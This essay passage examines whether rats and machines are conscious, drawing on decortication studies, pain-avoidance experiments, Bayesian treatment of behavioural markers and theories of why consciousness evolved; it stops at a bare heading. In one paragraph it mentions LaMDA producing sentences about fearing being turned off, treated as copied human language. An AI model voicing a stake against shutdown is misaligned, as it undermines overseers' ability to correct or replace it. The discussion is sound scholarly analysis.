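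Merker also relied on evidence from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most or all of the cerebral hemispheres. In 2004 he spent a week at Disney World with five families of such children. He saw the children giggle, play with toys and respond emotionally to what happened around them, and could not believe that they felt nothing. But Merker noted that children with the condition usually retain some cortex, and it may still work. Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) add in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* that a young brain can reorganise what remains. The children can also do far less than decorticate rats. They can smile, kick and turn towards something interesting, but they can't walk to another room to get food.

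Other evidence for Merker's theory comes from electrical stimulation. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* cites experiments in which rats still found stimulation of deep brain regions rewarding after losing the cortex. *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (Coppola, 2023) finds that in people, stimulating regions below the cortex produces more extreme changes than stimulating the cortex, including severe depression in one patient. Those who think feeling depends on the cortex reply that the signal may travel up to the cortex and produce the feeling there. This is possible in a patient with an intact cortex but not in a decorticate rat, although the rat cannot report whether it felt anything.

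Key and colleagues, who believe that human experience depends on the cortex, object that removing the superior colliculus has only modest effects on conscious vision in rodents and primates, whereas damage to the primary visual cortex makes people blind. This counts against the idea that we see with the superior colliculus. But Key and colleagues also maintain that behaviour doesn't show whether an animal has experiences. If so, they can't tell from a rodent's behaviour that it still sees consciously after losing its superior colliculus, so only the part of their argument about humans is secure.

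Shiller also considers whether experience might depend on the cortex in people and on the midbrain in rats. Something similar seems to have happened with vision. In fish, the equivalent of the superior colliculus guides both hunting and escape. In humans, the cortex does most of the visual processing, and the superior colliculus has narrower functions, such as directing the eyes, apparently without awareness. Perhaps the cortex gradually took over conscious functions as well. In that case, consciousness would have arisen twice in our ancestry, the second time in animals that already had it. Shiller also allows that people might still have some midbrain experiences they can't notice or report, though this seems hard to test.

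### Could rats do all this without experience?

The same experiments support the opposite conclusion if experience requires a cortex. Decorticate rats would then feel nothing, and their behaviour would show how much a rat can do without feeling. Shiller notes that Brian Key also drew on decortication when he argued in 2015 that fish feel no pain. Key and his colleagues cite a lesson from the nineteenth-century physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who removed the forebrains of frogs. Goltz concluded that an animal that fails to respond to a stimulus probably doesn't feel it, but that we can't infer anything about what an animal feels from a response.

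Goltz's rule is too strict, since without any evidence from behaviour nobody could have connected the human cortex with experience. But people with blindsight respond to things they say they can't see. White also reports that stimulation deep in the brain made some patients with Parkinson's disease cry without feeling sad, while others laughed and did feel amused. White takes this as support for the view that emotion arises below the cortex, but the crying patients show that the outward signs of an emotion can appear without the feeling. A decorticate rat that wrestles with enthusiasm might be enjoying itself, or it might be making the movements of play without any enjoyment.

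Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, thinks decorticate animals have feelings, rather than being awake without any experience. In his view, feelings tell an animal which of its competing needs to attend to, and a decorticate animal still has to choose between food, sleep and safety. But a machine could instead give each need a number and act on the largest, so the choosing alone doesn't prove that the rats have feelings.

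Even if decorticate rats feel nothing, intact rats may still be conscious. They might feel hunger but find food without relying on that feeling. Or they might have no experiences either. Shiller finds a straightforward argument for the second possibility. The cortex is essential to human consciousness and seems to do much less for rats, so it is harder to see what rats would use consciousness for.

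Coppola casts doubt on the first premise. Textbooks say that destroying the whole cortex puts people in a coma, but in the reported cases the cause was usually poisoning or metabolic failure, which may have damaged deeper regions too. According to another clinical text that Coppola cites, there is surprisingly little evidence that damage to the cortex alone causes a coma. The cortex may well be essential to human consciousness, but the evidence from brain damage is less conclusive than is usually claimed.

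### Could rats need consciousness only for harder tasks?

It is also possible that intact rats have conscious experience that depends on the cortex, and that they use this experience mainly for complex action. Removing the cortex would then remove experience and the abilities that depend on it, such as planning a route around an unfamiliar obstacle. Feeding and fighting would continue because they never depended on experience.

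This fits the pattern of losses, but it makes pain harder to explain. Rats without a cortex learn to avoid shocks. If intact rats learn this in the same way, pain isn't why they do it, and it would be odd for them to have pain they didn't need for avoiding harm. One answer is that intact rats learn both with and without pain, and that pain matters when the danger is harder to predict.

The cluster of abilities that Birch proposed would help test the idea that the cortex supports consciousness for harder tasks. The results would fit this idea if decorticate rats could still connect a tone with a puff of air that overlapped it, but could no longer time a response across a gap, adjust quickly to reversals or connect different senses. Researchers would have to leave the hippocampus undamaged, because rats need it for learning across a gap. They would also have to rule out poor eyesight and clumsiness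 as explanations, since the operation causes both.

If the rats kept all three abilities, consciousness that depends on the cortex could not be necessary for those abilities. But we still would not know whether the midbrain was conscious or the rats were managing without consciousness. To find out, researchers need subjects who can report what they feel. The philosopher Matthias Michel, who thinks that even seeing a dim light requires something like a cortex, told Scientific American that he would be most surprised by a person who lost the sensation of pain through damage to the cortex and got it back when researchers stimulated a region below it. A newer technique, transcranial focused ultrasound, may let researchers stimulate those deep regions without surgery.

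### What follows for other animals?

Shiller concludes that consciousness is probably either rarer or more widespread than many people think. If rats have experiences that depend on the midbrain, other vertebrates, such as fish and reptiles, may well have them too, because they also have midbrains. If rats don't have such experiences, consciousness may be limited to primates. The experiments count against the view that mammals in general are conscious but other vertebrates are not.

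Invented numbers make the reasoning clearer. Suppose someone starts out 40% confident that all mammals but no other vertebrates are conscious, 40% confident that vertebrates generally are, and 20% confident that only primates are. She thinks that the mild effects of decortication had a 20% chance of occurring if the first view is true, and a 50% chance on each of the others. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the first view should become

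(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.08 / 0.38 ≈ 21%.

Her confidence in the other two rises to about 53% and 26%. But mild effects are less surprising on the first view if rats might use consciousness only for complex action. If she raises the chance of mild effects on that view from 20% to 40%, her confidence in it falls only to about 35%. Shiller's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how plausible it is that rats have a conscious cortex they seldom need.

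### Pain without avoidance

Removing the whole cortex disrupts so many abilities at once that the results are hard to interpret. Smaller lesions can separate abilities that normally occur together. In *The affective component of pain in rodents* (2001), Johansen, Fields and Manning studied the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the brain. People with damage there can still detect a painful stimulus but find it less unpleasant.

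In one study, researchers injected formalin, an irritant that hurts for many minutes, into a hind paw of each rat while it was in a particular compartment. Rats usually respond by licking, guarding or shaking the paw. The researchers later measured how much the rats avoided that compartment when nothing was hurting them. Rats with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex still reacted to the injection, but they did not avoid the compartment.

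*Anterior cingulate cortex is crucial for contra- but not ipsi-lateral electro-acupuncture* gives figures from the same kind of test:

| | Time in the compartment before the injection | Time in the compartment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rats after a sham operation | 305 seconds | 184 seconds |
| Rats with cingulate damage | 316 seconds | 365 seconds |

The damaged rats didn't learn to avoid the compartment, but they probably didn't come to like it either, since the increase in the second group was not statistically significant. *Lesion of the Rostral Anterior Cingulate Cortex Eliminates the Aversiveness* (Qu, King and colleagues, 2011) reported a similar effect on the continuing pain that follows nerve damage. In *Differential Role of Anterior Cingulate Cortical Glutamatergic Neurons in Pain-Related Aversion Learning* (Jarrin, Pandit and colleagues, 2020), silencing neurons in the region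 with light also abolished the avoidance of the formalin compartment.

An obvious interpretation is that pain has two parts. One registers that something is wrong with the paw and starts the licking. The other is the unpleasantness, which gives the rat a reason to stay away next time. If so, unpleasantness has its own function in rats, and a rat without it would keep returning to places where it had been hurt. Such returns would be better evidence that feeling has a function than the licking is, since a simple reflex could produce the licking.

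Related experiments make it less likely that the damaged rats were instead bad at learning about places. Silencing a nearby region, the prelimbic cortex, also stopped rats from learning to avoid a compartment linked with formalin, but they could still learn to avoid one where lithium chloride had made them ill. However, *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus* notes that damage to the cingulate cortex interferes with avoidance after formalin but not, in some experiments, after electric shocks. Perhaps the region matters more for lasting pain than for a brief shock.

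A sceptic can accept all of these results without assuming that the rats feel anything. Johansen and Fields (2004) titled a later paper *Glutamatergic activation of anterior cingulate cortex produces an aversive teaching signal*. Suppose the rat's brain stores a value for each compartment, starting at zero, and the signal lowers the value of the current one whenever the paw is injured. An intact rat then avoids that compartment because its value is low. Damage to the cingulate cortex blocks the signal, so the value stays at zero, while a separate pathway still produces the licking. As with incentive learning, the explanation works whether or not the signal feels like anything.

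The same region affects how unpleasant people say pain is, and the sceptic has to explain this. The sceptic can reply that in people a feeling accompanies the teaching signal, but the signal causes the learning. To test this reply, researchers would need people who learned to avoid a place where they had been injured, even though they sincerely said the injury had not bothered them at all.

The result also seems to conflict with findings from rats without a cortex. Losing the cingulate cortex alone prevents rats from learning to avoid a place associated with pain from formalin, yet rats that have lost the entire cortex learn to avoid shocks. The difference between formalin and shocks might explain this. Shiller suggests instead that the midbrain may be able to respond to pain by itself, but that a cortex without its cingulate region suppresses this response. This suggestion is based on Merker's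 discussion of the Sprague effect, in which damage to the superior colliculus on one side partly restores vision lost through damage to the visual cortex on the other.

The two explanations make different predictions about a rat that has lost its whole cortex and then receives formalin. If the midbrain can cope once the cortex stops interfering, the rat should learn to avoid the compartment. If avoiding a place linked with lasting pain requires the cingulate cortex, the rat should go back in.

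## Would passing the tests show that the machine was conscious?

Scientists also test whether octopuses, and other animals whose brains are very unlike ours, avoid a compartment where something hurt them. A robot rat would pass this test by definition. Whether that should convince anyone that the robot feels pain depends on why avoidance is evidence of pain in a living animal.

### Why markers are evidence in animals

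Andrews and Birch describe three markers of pain. Wound tending means nursing and protecting an injury until it heals. In a motivational trade-off, an animal gives up something it values to get away from a harmful stimulus, but only when the stimulus is severe enough. For example, a rat might cross a floor that gives weak shocks to reach sugar water, but refuse when the shocks get stronger. Conditioned place preference covers the compartment test and its reverse, in which an animal comes to favour a place where it received a painkiller.

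These behaviours count as markers because pain makes people do the same things. People guard a sprained ankle because it hurts, so pain is a likely cause when a rat guards its paw. The philosopher Michael Tye argues that when two creatures behave alike in the same situation, we may infer that the behaviour has the same cause in both, unless we have a reason to think otherwise. Dung adds that the inference is stronger when the behaviour closely matches ours and the animal is biologically similar to us, so we need more behavioural evidence from a crab than from a rat. Evidence of this kind has changed people's minds about invertebrates, and British law now recognises crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient.

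A marker only raises a probability, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase. If someone's odds that an animal is conscious are O before she learns about the marker, afterwards they should be

O × P(marker if conscious) / P(marker if not conscious).

Suppose she gives rats a 50% chance of being conscious, or odds of 1 to 1, and thinks a conscious animal is four times as likely as an unconscious one to show the marker. If rats show it, her odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. Another marker with the same ratio would raise them to 16 to 1, or about 94%, but only if the two were independent. Guarding a paw and avoiding a compartment could both result from one injury signal, in which case seeing both would add little to seeing one.

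Nobody can measure the denominator of that fraction directly. Browning and Veit point out in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness* (2020) that researchers would have to check for the marker in creatures without consciousness, and they would need a working test of consciousness to find those creatures.

Georgia Mason and Michelle Lavery, whose work Dung describes, check markers of consciousness against subjects that most researchers assume to be unconscious. These are plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, mammals and birds without a cerebrum, and people who are asleep, under anaesthesia or unaware of a stimulus. A marker is weak evidence of consciousness if such subjects show it. Unlearned reactions such as fleeing or crying out, and some simple kinds of learning, are weak evidence for this reason.

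Elizabeth Irvine has argued that even trade-offs occur, in a simple form, in a nematode worm with 302 neurons. Nematodes also learn to avoid harmful things, and Birch thinks it would be credulous to conclude from that alone that they are conscious. The choice of subjects is also open to dispute, because anyone who thinks, like Merker, that the midbrain produces experience may not agree that every mammal without a cerebrum is unconscious.

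### Machines built to copy

Researchers at Imperial College London have built a robotic patient that makes pained faces, modelled on typical human ones, when trainee doctors press on it. A pained face is good evidence of pain in a person, but not in this robot, because the expression is copied and would look the same whether or not anything hurt. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem, and it can arise without any intent to deceive.

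The problem is most familiar from language. In 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine leaked conversations in which Google's language model LaMDA produced sentences about a deep fear of being turned off. The same sentences from a person would be evidence of fear, but LaMDA was trained on a vast amount of human writing, much of it about people's feelings.

A robot rat doesn't talk, so engineers would train it on recordings of rats instead of human writing. Suppose they film thousands of rats with injured paws and adjust a network until the robot guards its paw in the same way. The robot will end up guarding its paw whether or not it feels anything, so the two probabilities in the fraction are almost equal and the ratio is close to 1. Someone who was 10% confident that the robot was conscious should still be about 10% confident after seeing it guard its paw.

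Animals sometimes fake a marker too. A plover drags its wing as if it were broken, which draws foxes away from the nest. But that display evolved because of its effect on foxes, and no animal evolved to influence scientists' measurements, such as how long it spends in a compartment. Andrews and Birch therefore think that when an octopus shows many varied markers, the best explanation is that it is sentient.

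Schwitzgebel (2026) makes a similar argument in *AI and Consciousness* by comparing machines with mimics in nature. Predators avoid monarch butterflies because they are toxic, and viceroy butterflies have evolved similar wings, which put off the same predators. Anyone who knows this can't infer from a viceroy's wings that it is toxic. In the same way, anyone who knows that engineers designed a machine to display the outward signs of consciousness can't infer consciousness from those signs. The argument doesn't show that the machine is unconscious, just as the viceroy's mimicry doesn't show that it is good to eat, and viceroys do in fact taste bad to birds.

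Schwitzgebel defines a mimic as something that looks or acts as it does because of the effect on an observer. AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go largely by playing against itself, is not a mimic. By this definition, neither is the virtual rodent that Aldarondo and colleagues trained on recordings of rats, because they wanted to study the brain, not to fool anyone. Yet its rat-like movements are no better evidence of experience than the robotic patient's face. The audience therefore matters less than the definition suggests. The inference from rat-like movement to experience fails because the training rewards resemblance itself.

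Shevlin (2025), in *Behaviourism's Revenge*, imagines that we make friends with aliens who have science and art, and then discover that our best theories imply that their brains produce no experience. He asks whether we should believe the theories or revise them. It would be reasonable to revise them, because the aliens developed their art without learning from us how conscious beings behave. Shevlin notes that the behaviour of language models, by contrast, derives from ours, a point he credits to Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober.

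These arguments for dismissing copied behaviour as evidence depend on the assumption that a machine could copy it without being conscious. A robot face could obviously wince under pressure without being conscious, but it is much less obvious that an unconscious machine could do everything a rat does in its life. Perhaps most unconscious networks would fail at something, however long engineers trained them. If 90% of conscious networks and only 10% of unconscious ones could learn to pass the full range of tests, the ratio would be 9, and passing would raise the probability of consciousness from 10% to 50%. Nobody knows the real percentages. But anyone who assumes that the ratio is close to 1 is assuming that a machine can pass without consciousness, and the robot rat was supposed to help us find out whether it can.

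Andrews and Birch make an exception for the emulated rat, even though it is the most thorough copy of all, because its builders copy neurons and connections rather than behaviour. The robot then guards its paw without anyone having adjusted it to do so. In practice, scientists could not measure every property of every neuron in a rat, so they would have to estimate some of them. If they kept changing their estimates until the robot licked its paw convincingly, they would be training it to match behaviour, and the gaming problem would partly return.

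### Could the same tests serve rats and robots?

Dung agrees that engineers could build an unconscious machine to pass almost any test. But he thinks the best tests of animal consciousness are also good tests of machine consciousness, provided that nobody built the machine to pass them. He compares machines built for a test with ad hoc hypotheses in science. A theory gains little support from fitting a fact if its author adjusted it to fit, and more from predicting a fact the author hadn't used.

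Dung recommends testing a machine for Birch's cluster of abilities, which should disappear together when a mask hides the stimulus. He also recommends the eye-movement experiment, in which seen and unseen cues had opposite effects in both people and monkeys. If a machine showed either pattern without being designed to, the resemblance to human consciousness would be a strange coincidence unless the machine was conscious. Dung thinks we would then have as much reason to call it conscious as we have for bees or octopuses. He chooses those animals because their brains are unlike ours, so even on his view we would have more reason to call rats conscious, because their brains are more like ours. He also admits that a machine might resemble us in many details and still lack a mechanism that consciousness requires.

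Whether a machine counts as built for a test depends on how narrowly its design fits the test, which is a matter of degree, and not on what its engineers intended. Dung thinks that if two machines are physically identical, passing must be equally good evidence of consciousness in both, even if only one was designed to pass. It is a good sign that a machine wasn't built for the test if the ability surprised its designers, or if they finished the machine before anyone had thought of the test.

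The network controlling Merel's virtual rodent learned from rewards, while Aldarondo's learned to copy real rats. If Merel's rodent had a leg that could be damaged, and it began to guard the leg although guarding itself was never rewarded, this would be some evidence of pain. It would be weaker evidence than in a rat, because guarding also keeps the leg usable and so brings more rewards later, whether or not anything hurts. If the likelihood ratio were 2 instead of 4, someone who started out 10% confident that the machine was conscious would become about 18% confident.

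But a machine like this would probably fail the strict standard for the robot rat. It might learn to forage, hide and fight as well as a rat does, but nothing would make it groom itself in the same order or make the same mistakes in a maze, so an observer could tell it from a real rat. The more exactly a robot matches real rats, the more likely it is that its makers copied them in its training or its wiring. The best behavioural evidence of machine consciousness might therefore come from a robot that is as capable as a rat but behaves noticeably differently.

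In *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Pennartz, Farisco and Evers also look for indicators that could apply to rodents and robots alike. They think that consciousness gives an animal a survey of its body and surroundings, which it uses to make complex decisions. They propose six indicators:

- goal-directed behaviour, which changes when the goal loses its value
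- anatomy and physiology suited to combining information from several senses
- metacognition and performance on tests of perception
- episodic memory, which records what happened, where and when
- susceptibility to illusions and to images that seem to switch between two forms
- certain ways of using vision to act and move around in space

They would combine the results into a graded score, somewhat like the Glasgow Coma Scale that doctors use for unresponsive patients. No single indicator would be decisive, and a low score wouldn't prove that a creature lacked consciousness. In 2019 they judged that neural networks and agile robots did not yet show enough signs of consciousness. They recommended watching machines over long periods, as biologists watch animals, rather than relying on a brief test like Turing's.

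Long observation would expose a machine that had learned only one trick. But a robot rat would match a real rat on every behavioural indicator and differ only in its anatomy and physiology. If its makers had trained it on recordings of rats, the agreement among its scores would be little evidence that it was conscious. The recordings would explain all of its scores, but they can't explain why the indicators occur together in a real rat.

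Browning and Veit doubt that tests developed on people can be extended to machines. Experiments such as those with masked pictures compare people's conscious and unconscious processes, but the people are conscious throughout. A machine that has never been conscious may work quite differently. Similarly, they point out, dead animals decompose and living ones don't, but that doesn't mean a rock is alive because it isn't decomposing.

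Similar brains and shared ancestry give us some reason to extend the tests from humans to animals, but machines have neither. Dung accepts that this is a problem in extending tests from humans, but thinks that closer similarities in behaviour, together with support from theories, gradually reduce it. That reply is more convincing for bees than for robots, because a computer can often produce the same behaviour easily, for example by storing the time when a tone stopped.

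### Does the robot weaken the evidence about rats?

Sceptics about insect consciousness, such as the biologist Shelley Adamo, regard insects as what Birch calls "natural zombies", which behave in sophisticated ways but have no experience. They often argue that a robot could do the same things without being conscious. If this argument works for insects, it should also work for rats. Nothing a rat does would then count as evidence that it is conscious, because a robot rat could do the same.

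Suppose someone believes that 80% of conscious animals and 20% of unconscious ones would show a certain marker, and the robot leads her to raise the second figure to 40%. The ratio of the two figures falls from 4 to 2, so finding the marker in rats raises her confidence that they are conscious from 50% to 67%, instead of to 80%. If the similarity of rat brains to human brains, together with our common descent, doubles the odds, she is back at 80%. But she can't count this evidence again if she already relied on it in choosing 50%.

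The brains and ancestry of rats provide good evidence that they are conscious. For example, damage to the cingulate cortex affects pain in similar ways in rats and people, and both species need the hippocampus for trace conditioning. This kind of evidence is weaker for bees, which have only about a million neurons, arranged very differently from ours, and whose last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago. Even if the robot weakened every behavioural marker equally, the case for consciousness would remain much stronger for rats than for bees.

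It isn't clear, though, that she should have changed her figure from 20% to 40%. Wax apples prove that something can look like an apple without being one, but they give nobody a reason to doubt that the apples on a tree are real. She needs to know how often an unconscious animal would show the marker, and a robot that engineers designed is poor evidence of that. Nematodes and severed spinal cords are a more serious challenge, because they contain real neurons that evolved.

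The sceptics' argument would also apply to people. A network might one day copy everything people do, including their conversations about feelings. If that meant behaviour was no longer evidence of consciousness, then people's behaviour would not be evidence that they are conscious. Anyone who still thought other people were conscious would need another reason, such as the similarity of their brains to her own, and a rat's brain is somewhat similar too.

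### How could anyone establish that the machine was unconscious?

The puzzle about why rats are conscious depends on there being a machine that can do what rats do without being conscious, and passing the tests can't show that a machine lacks consciousness. Unless consciousness somehow made the tests harder to pass, the robot's success would either raise the probability that it is conscious or leave it unchanged.

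With the invented numbers, the robot trained on rats has a 90% chance of being unconscious after the tests, and the one that learned without rat data has about an 82% chance. But these figures depend on starting with a 10% chance that each robot is conscious. Starting at 50% would leave a 50% chance that the first robot is unconscious and a 33% chance that the second is. The confidence behind the puzzle therefore comes from what people believed about machines before anyone tested one.

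*Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (2020) describes two ways to tell whether a machine is conscious. One is to find the correct theory of consciousness and see whether the machine satisfies it. The other is to use a test that doesn't depend on which theory is correct. A behavioural test can't show that the robot rat is unconscious, so anyone who claims it is unconscious needs a theory, and the leading theories disagree about which robots have experiences.

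An engineer who opened the machine to find out whether it felt pain would still need a theory of which mechanisms produce experience. If she found a pressure sensor connected directly to the motors of its face, she could explain its wince completely without mentioning pain. But that explanation wouldn't by itself show that pain was absent, because a neuroscientist who could trace every signal in a rat from its injured paw to its tongue could also explain why it licks the paw without mentioning pain.

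Andrews and Birch think we can't yet use current theories to tell whether the machine is conscious. Researchers built those theories to fit evidence from people, and that evidence doesn't show which features of our brains are essential to consciousness and which just accompany it. Biologists have a similar difficulty when they ask whether all life needs DNA, because they have only life on Earth to study. Research on rats doesn't solve the problem, since rats and people very probably inherited consciousness from the same ancestor.

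Octopuses and insects may have evolved consciousness separately. If the same kind of processing occurred in all these groups, a robot without that processing would be a better candidate for an unconscious machine. There would still be room for doubt, because a feature can evolve repeatedly without being essential. For example, lenses have evolved many times in eyes, but the nautilus can see without one because light enters its eye through a pinhole.

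Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, show how much a verdict depends on such theoretical choices. They distinguish five levels of description that might be crucial for consciousness: behaviour, computation, causal structure, the whole organism, and the organism in its environment. Their model combines the credence someone gives each level with the evidence that a machine has the relevant features. By varying the assumptions, they obtained probabilities of consciousness from below 1% to about 80% for current language models. They present this range to show how sensitive the result is to the assumptions, not as an estimate.

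People would disagree about the robot rat in a similar way. Someone who thought only behaviour mattered would consider it as likely to be conscious as a real rat, while someone who thought only organisms could be conscious might give it almost no chance. The model also gives more weight to evidence about fine-grained organisation than to surface evidence, so it would rate the emulated rat as more likely to be conscious than a network that had only learned to behave like a rat.

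### An artificial agent that can be fooled

In September 2026 the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, with Grimbly and other colleagues, tried to apply this kind of reasoning to a program that moves around a simple virtual world and must satisfy three different needs to "survive". In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, they asked how anyone could tell whether the program had feelings.

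They began with a test that researchers on animal and artificial consciousness had chosen in an informal vote at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu. It is a form of place preference in which the reward is a drug. An animal may return to a place where it found food because evolution programmed it to seek nutrients. But zebrafish also return to places where they received drugs with no nutritional value, and the obvious explanation is that they like how the drugs feel.

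Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would do something similar, although they report no results. The agent can only infer its needs from limited signals. If one signal had always accompanied energy and the experimenters then placed it where there was none, the agent would infer that it could satisfy its need there. It would keep going back until the shortage became too large for the false signal to mask.

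Solms and colleagues expect critics to object that the experimenters would merely have hijacked a reward signal. They reply that the same description fits human addiction, and that any behaviour must have some mechanism. They therefore think that passing the test would not settle whether the agent had feelings, and that researchers would have to examine the mechanism and decide whether it could reasonably be a basis for consciousness. They want researchers to agree on the criteria beforehand, so that nobody changes them when a machine succeeds.

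Solms and colleagues think the mechanism could be such a basis because the agent's states are good or bad for the agent itself. Meeting one of its needs doesn't make up for another, just as an animal in a burning building can't make up for a lack of oxygen by keeping cool, and the agent gives priority to the most pressing one. The agent also has a model of its own body, which can be wrong, and they call the states in this model subjective. They conclude that there could be something it is like to be the agent.

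This argument relies on two meanings of "subjective". The agent's estimate of its energy is subjective in that it belongs to the agent and may be mistaken, but it doesn't follow that the agent feels anything. A greenhouse controller with a faulty thermometer also has a mistaken estimate. It can track heat and moisture separately and deal with the more urgent one first. Solms and colleagues would answer that their agent also acts on its own uncertainty, which they identify with feeling. But they acknowledge that the present version doesn't observe its uncertainty. The uncertainty is a property of its beliefs and mainly leads it to seek information.

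They also describe two zombies for comparison. One detects that the drug provides no nutrition and stops visiting. The other has a faulty sensor that registers the drug as food, so it passes the test but soon runs out of fuel. A longer test would distinguish both from the agent, so neither zombie would pass every test.

The agent's world is simple enough that someone might be able to build a lookup table of its behaviour, at least for a short run. A robot controlled by the table would return to the false signal as often as the agent did, without inferring anything about its needs. On Solms and colleagues' account, this robot would feel nothing, as the puzzle about rats requires. But the same account implies that a robot rat with the agent's mechanism would have feelings, so its success on the tests would not show that rats could do the same without feelings.

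## Could consciousness be useful to rats if a machine can do without it?

If a robot rat passed every test and felt nothing, it would show that a rat's abilities can exist without conscious experience, but such experience might still be what gives real rats those abilities. Natural selection acts only on the variants that exist in a population, so a trait can spread because it is useful even if an engineer could get the same result in other ways.

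*Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives examples of different ways to do the same job. Fireflies glow by oxidising a chemical in their own cells, while deep-sea anglerfish house glowing bacteria that use a different reaction. Mammals grind food with teeth, and birds grind it with swallowed stones. A human arm needs blood to work, but a robot arm doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares think consciousness may similarly have an important function in people that could be performed without it.

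They also argue that a body without a brain, if wired to the right nerve signals, would sneeze but feel nothing, so the feeling must come from additional parts. They expect the same of thinking, since the chess computer Deep Blue beat the best human player without being conscious. But the feeling of a sneeze comes from the sneeze and does little to produce it, whereas pain may be what keeps a rat away from a place where it was hurt. Deep Blue also never had to weigh competing needs, as a rat does when it chooses between eating and hiding.

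### What would have to be true

It is easier to think of a use for consciousness than to show that it evolved because of that use. Flanagan and Polger wrote in 1995 that they had looked far and wide for a credible account and found none. They wanted to know, for example, whether conscious animals had ever competed with unconscious ones and won. If consciousness spread among the ancestors of rats because it was useful, three things must be true:

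1. Experience, or the brain process it consists in, affected what the animals did.
2. The animals differed in it, and their offspring inherited the differences.
3. Animals with more of it, or with a particular kind, left more offspring as a result.

The human experiments with unseen cues give some support to the first condition. Nobody has direct evidence for the other two, because they concern animals that died hundreds of millions of years ago.

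The advantage need not have been large. Suppose a conscious variant leaves 1% more offspring than its rivals. The ratio of conscious to unconscious animals then grows by a factor of 1.01 in each generation, and after n generations it is

(starting ratio) × 1.01ⁿ.

If the variant starts out in one animal in a thousand and chance doesn't eliminate it early, it will be in 999 out of a thousand after about 1,400 generations. An unconscious design with a 2% advantage would never have spread if no mutation produced it, because its starting ratio would be 0, and 0 × 1.02ⁿ is still 0. So an engineer's success with that design wouldn't show that it was ever available to the ancestors of rats.

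Even if consciousness is useful to rats now, that may not be why it evolved. Mikhalevich notes in *Consciousness at sea* (2025) that a trait can acquire a new use after it evolves. In *The function(s) of consciousness* (2024), Lacalli notes that consciousness may let animals change inborn behaviour within a lifetime instead of over many generations, but that this general benefit doesn't explain what the first conscious animals gained. He suggests that consciousness first let an animal's memories of what had happened to it change its motives.

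### The range of proposals

In November 2025 a Royal Society journal published a special issue on what consciousness evolved to do, with 28 contributors. In their introduction, *The Evolutionary Functions of Consciousness*, Fitch, Allen and Roskies sort the proposals by whether they concern the future, the present or the past. On some accounts, consciousness helps an animal learn what will be useful later, as in Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory of unlimited associative learning. On others, it helps the animal choose between competing needs now, or combines recent events into a coherent present.

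The contributors also disagree about which animals are conscious. Nicholas Humphrey limits phenomenal consciousness to birds and mammals, while Lars Chittka and colleagues look for signs of it in insects. Joseph LeDoux thinks that rats and other non-human mammals might have only "pre-conscious" states, such as gut feelings with no specific content.

Some of the proposals make predictions about rats. Andrews and Noam Miller suggest that sentience became useful because it helped animals live in groups, by making separation feel bad and company feel good. If so, rats should sometimes accept bodily pain to end their isolation. Crystal argues that rats have episodic memory, and that conscious recall lets an animal use details that didn't seem important at the time. A rat should then be able to answer an unexpected question about where it found something, as well as questions it has trained for.

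Fitch and colleagues chose contributors who had already written about the functions of consciousness, so the issue doesn't survey the whole field. In *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025) say there is no definitive answer yet. They assume that consciousness has a function because the assumption leads to testable predictions.

### A common scale for competing needs

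A rat that is cold, hungry and afraid can't warm itself, eat and hide at once. The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that pleasure is a common currency for such decisions, and Simon Brown and Birch develop the idea in the special issue. On this view, the brain turns each need or threat into an amount of good or bad feeling, adds up the amounts for each option and chooses the one with the best total.

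Suppose a rat values tasty food at 5, ordinary food at 2 and staying in its nest at 0, and crossing a cold room subtracts 3. The rat should cross the room for the tasty food (5 − 3 = 2) but not for the ordinary food (2 − 3 = −1). If the floor also gives a shock that subtracts another 3, the tasty food comes to −1 and the rat should stay in its nest. Real rats do put up with cold to reach tastier food, according to *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025).

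A stricter test would check whether a rat's choices are consistent. Experimenters could measure how much cold it will accept for a certain food, then how strong a shock it will accept for the same food. If the rat uses one scale, those results should predict how it chooses between the cold and the shock, even if it has never compared them before. Separate rules for each pair of needs might not produce the same consistency.

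Brown and Birch think the trade-offs of nematode worms are too inflexible to require consciousness. Hermit crabs, by contrast, take many circumstances into account when deciding whether to leave a shell or fight for another one. But a flexible system could still be unconscious, since the calculation above uses only addition and subtraction. Colin Klein and Andrew Barron, who propose a similar common currency in insects, say that moving about and choosing between actions isn't enough for consciousness. They think a system must also make its choices in the right way, which would exclude many robots.

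Moncoucy and colleagues explain that a rat needs an internal currency because it can't calculate how many descendants an action will bring it. Evolution has instead given it signals that roughly track what is good for it. The researchers think these signals are feelings, and they cite people with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage. These people can say where they are injured but no longer care, and they don't protect themselves even from lasting harm. They resemble the rats with cingulate damage that kept entering the compartment where they had been hurt.

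This is good evidence that unpleasantness affects what people do. But people with asymbolia have lost the unpleasantness while remaining conscious of a sensation. Mikhalevich argues that if natural selection favoured valence, the goodness or badness of mental states, then consciousness is an adaptation only if valence and consciousness are parts of the same trait. If a brain can value things without feeling anything, natural selection may have favoured only the valuing. The finding that thirsty people drank more after seeing masked happy faces suggests that valuing can sometimes happen without feeling.

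Moncoucy and colleagues also argue that animals eventually seek feelings for their own sake, so experience can't be a mere by-product. People eat sugar for the taste even when it harms them, and rats drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. But Solms's artificial agent should also keep returning to a false energy signal, and it is far from clear that the agent feels anything. When an animal pursues a signal that no longer tracks what is good for it, this shows that the animal uses the signal, but not that it feels anything.

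### An alarm, followed by alertness

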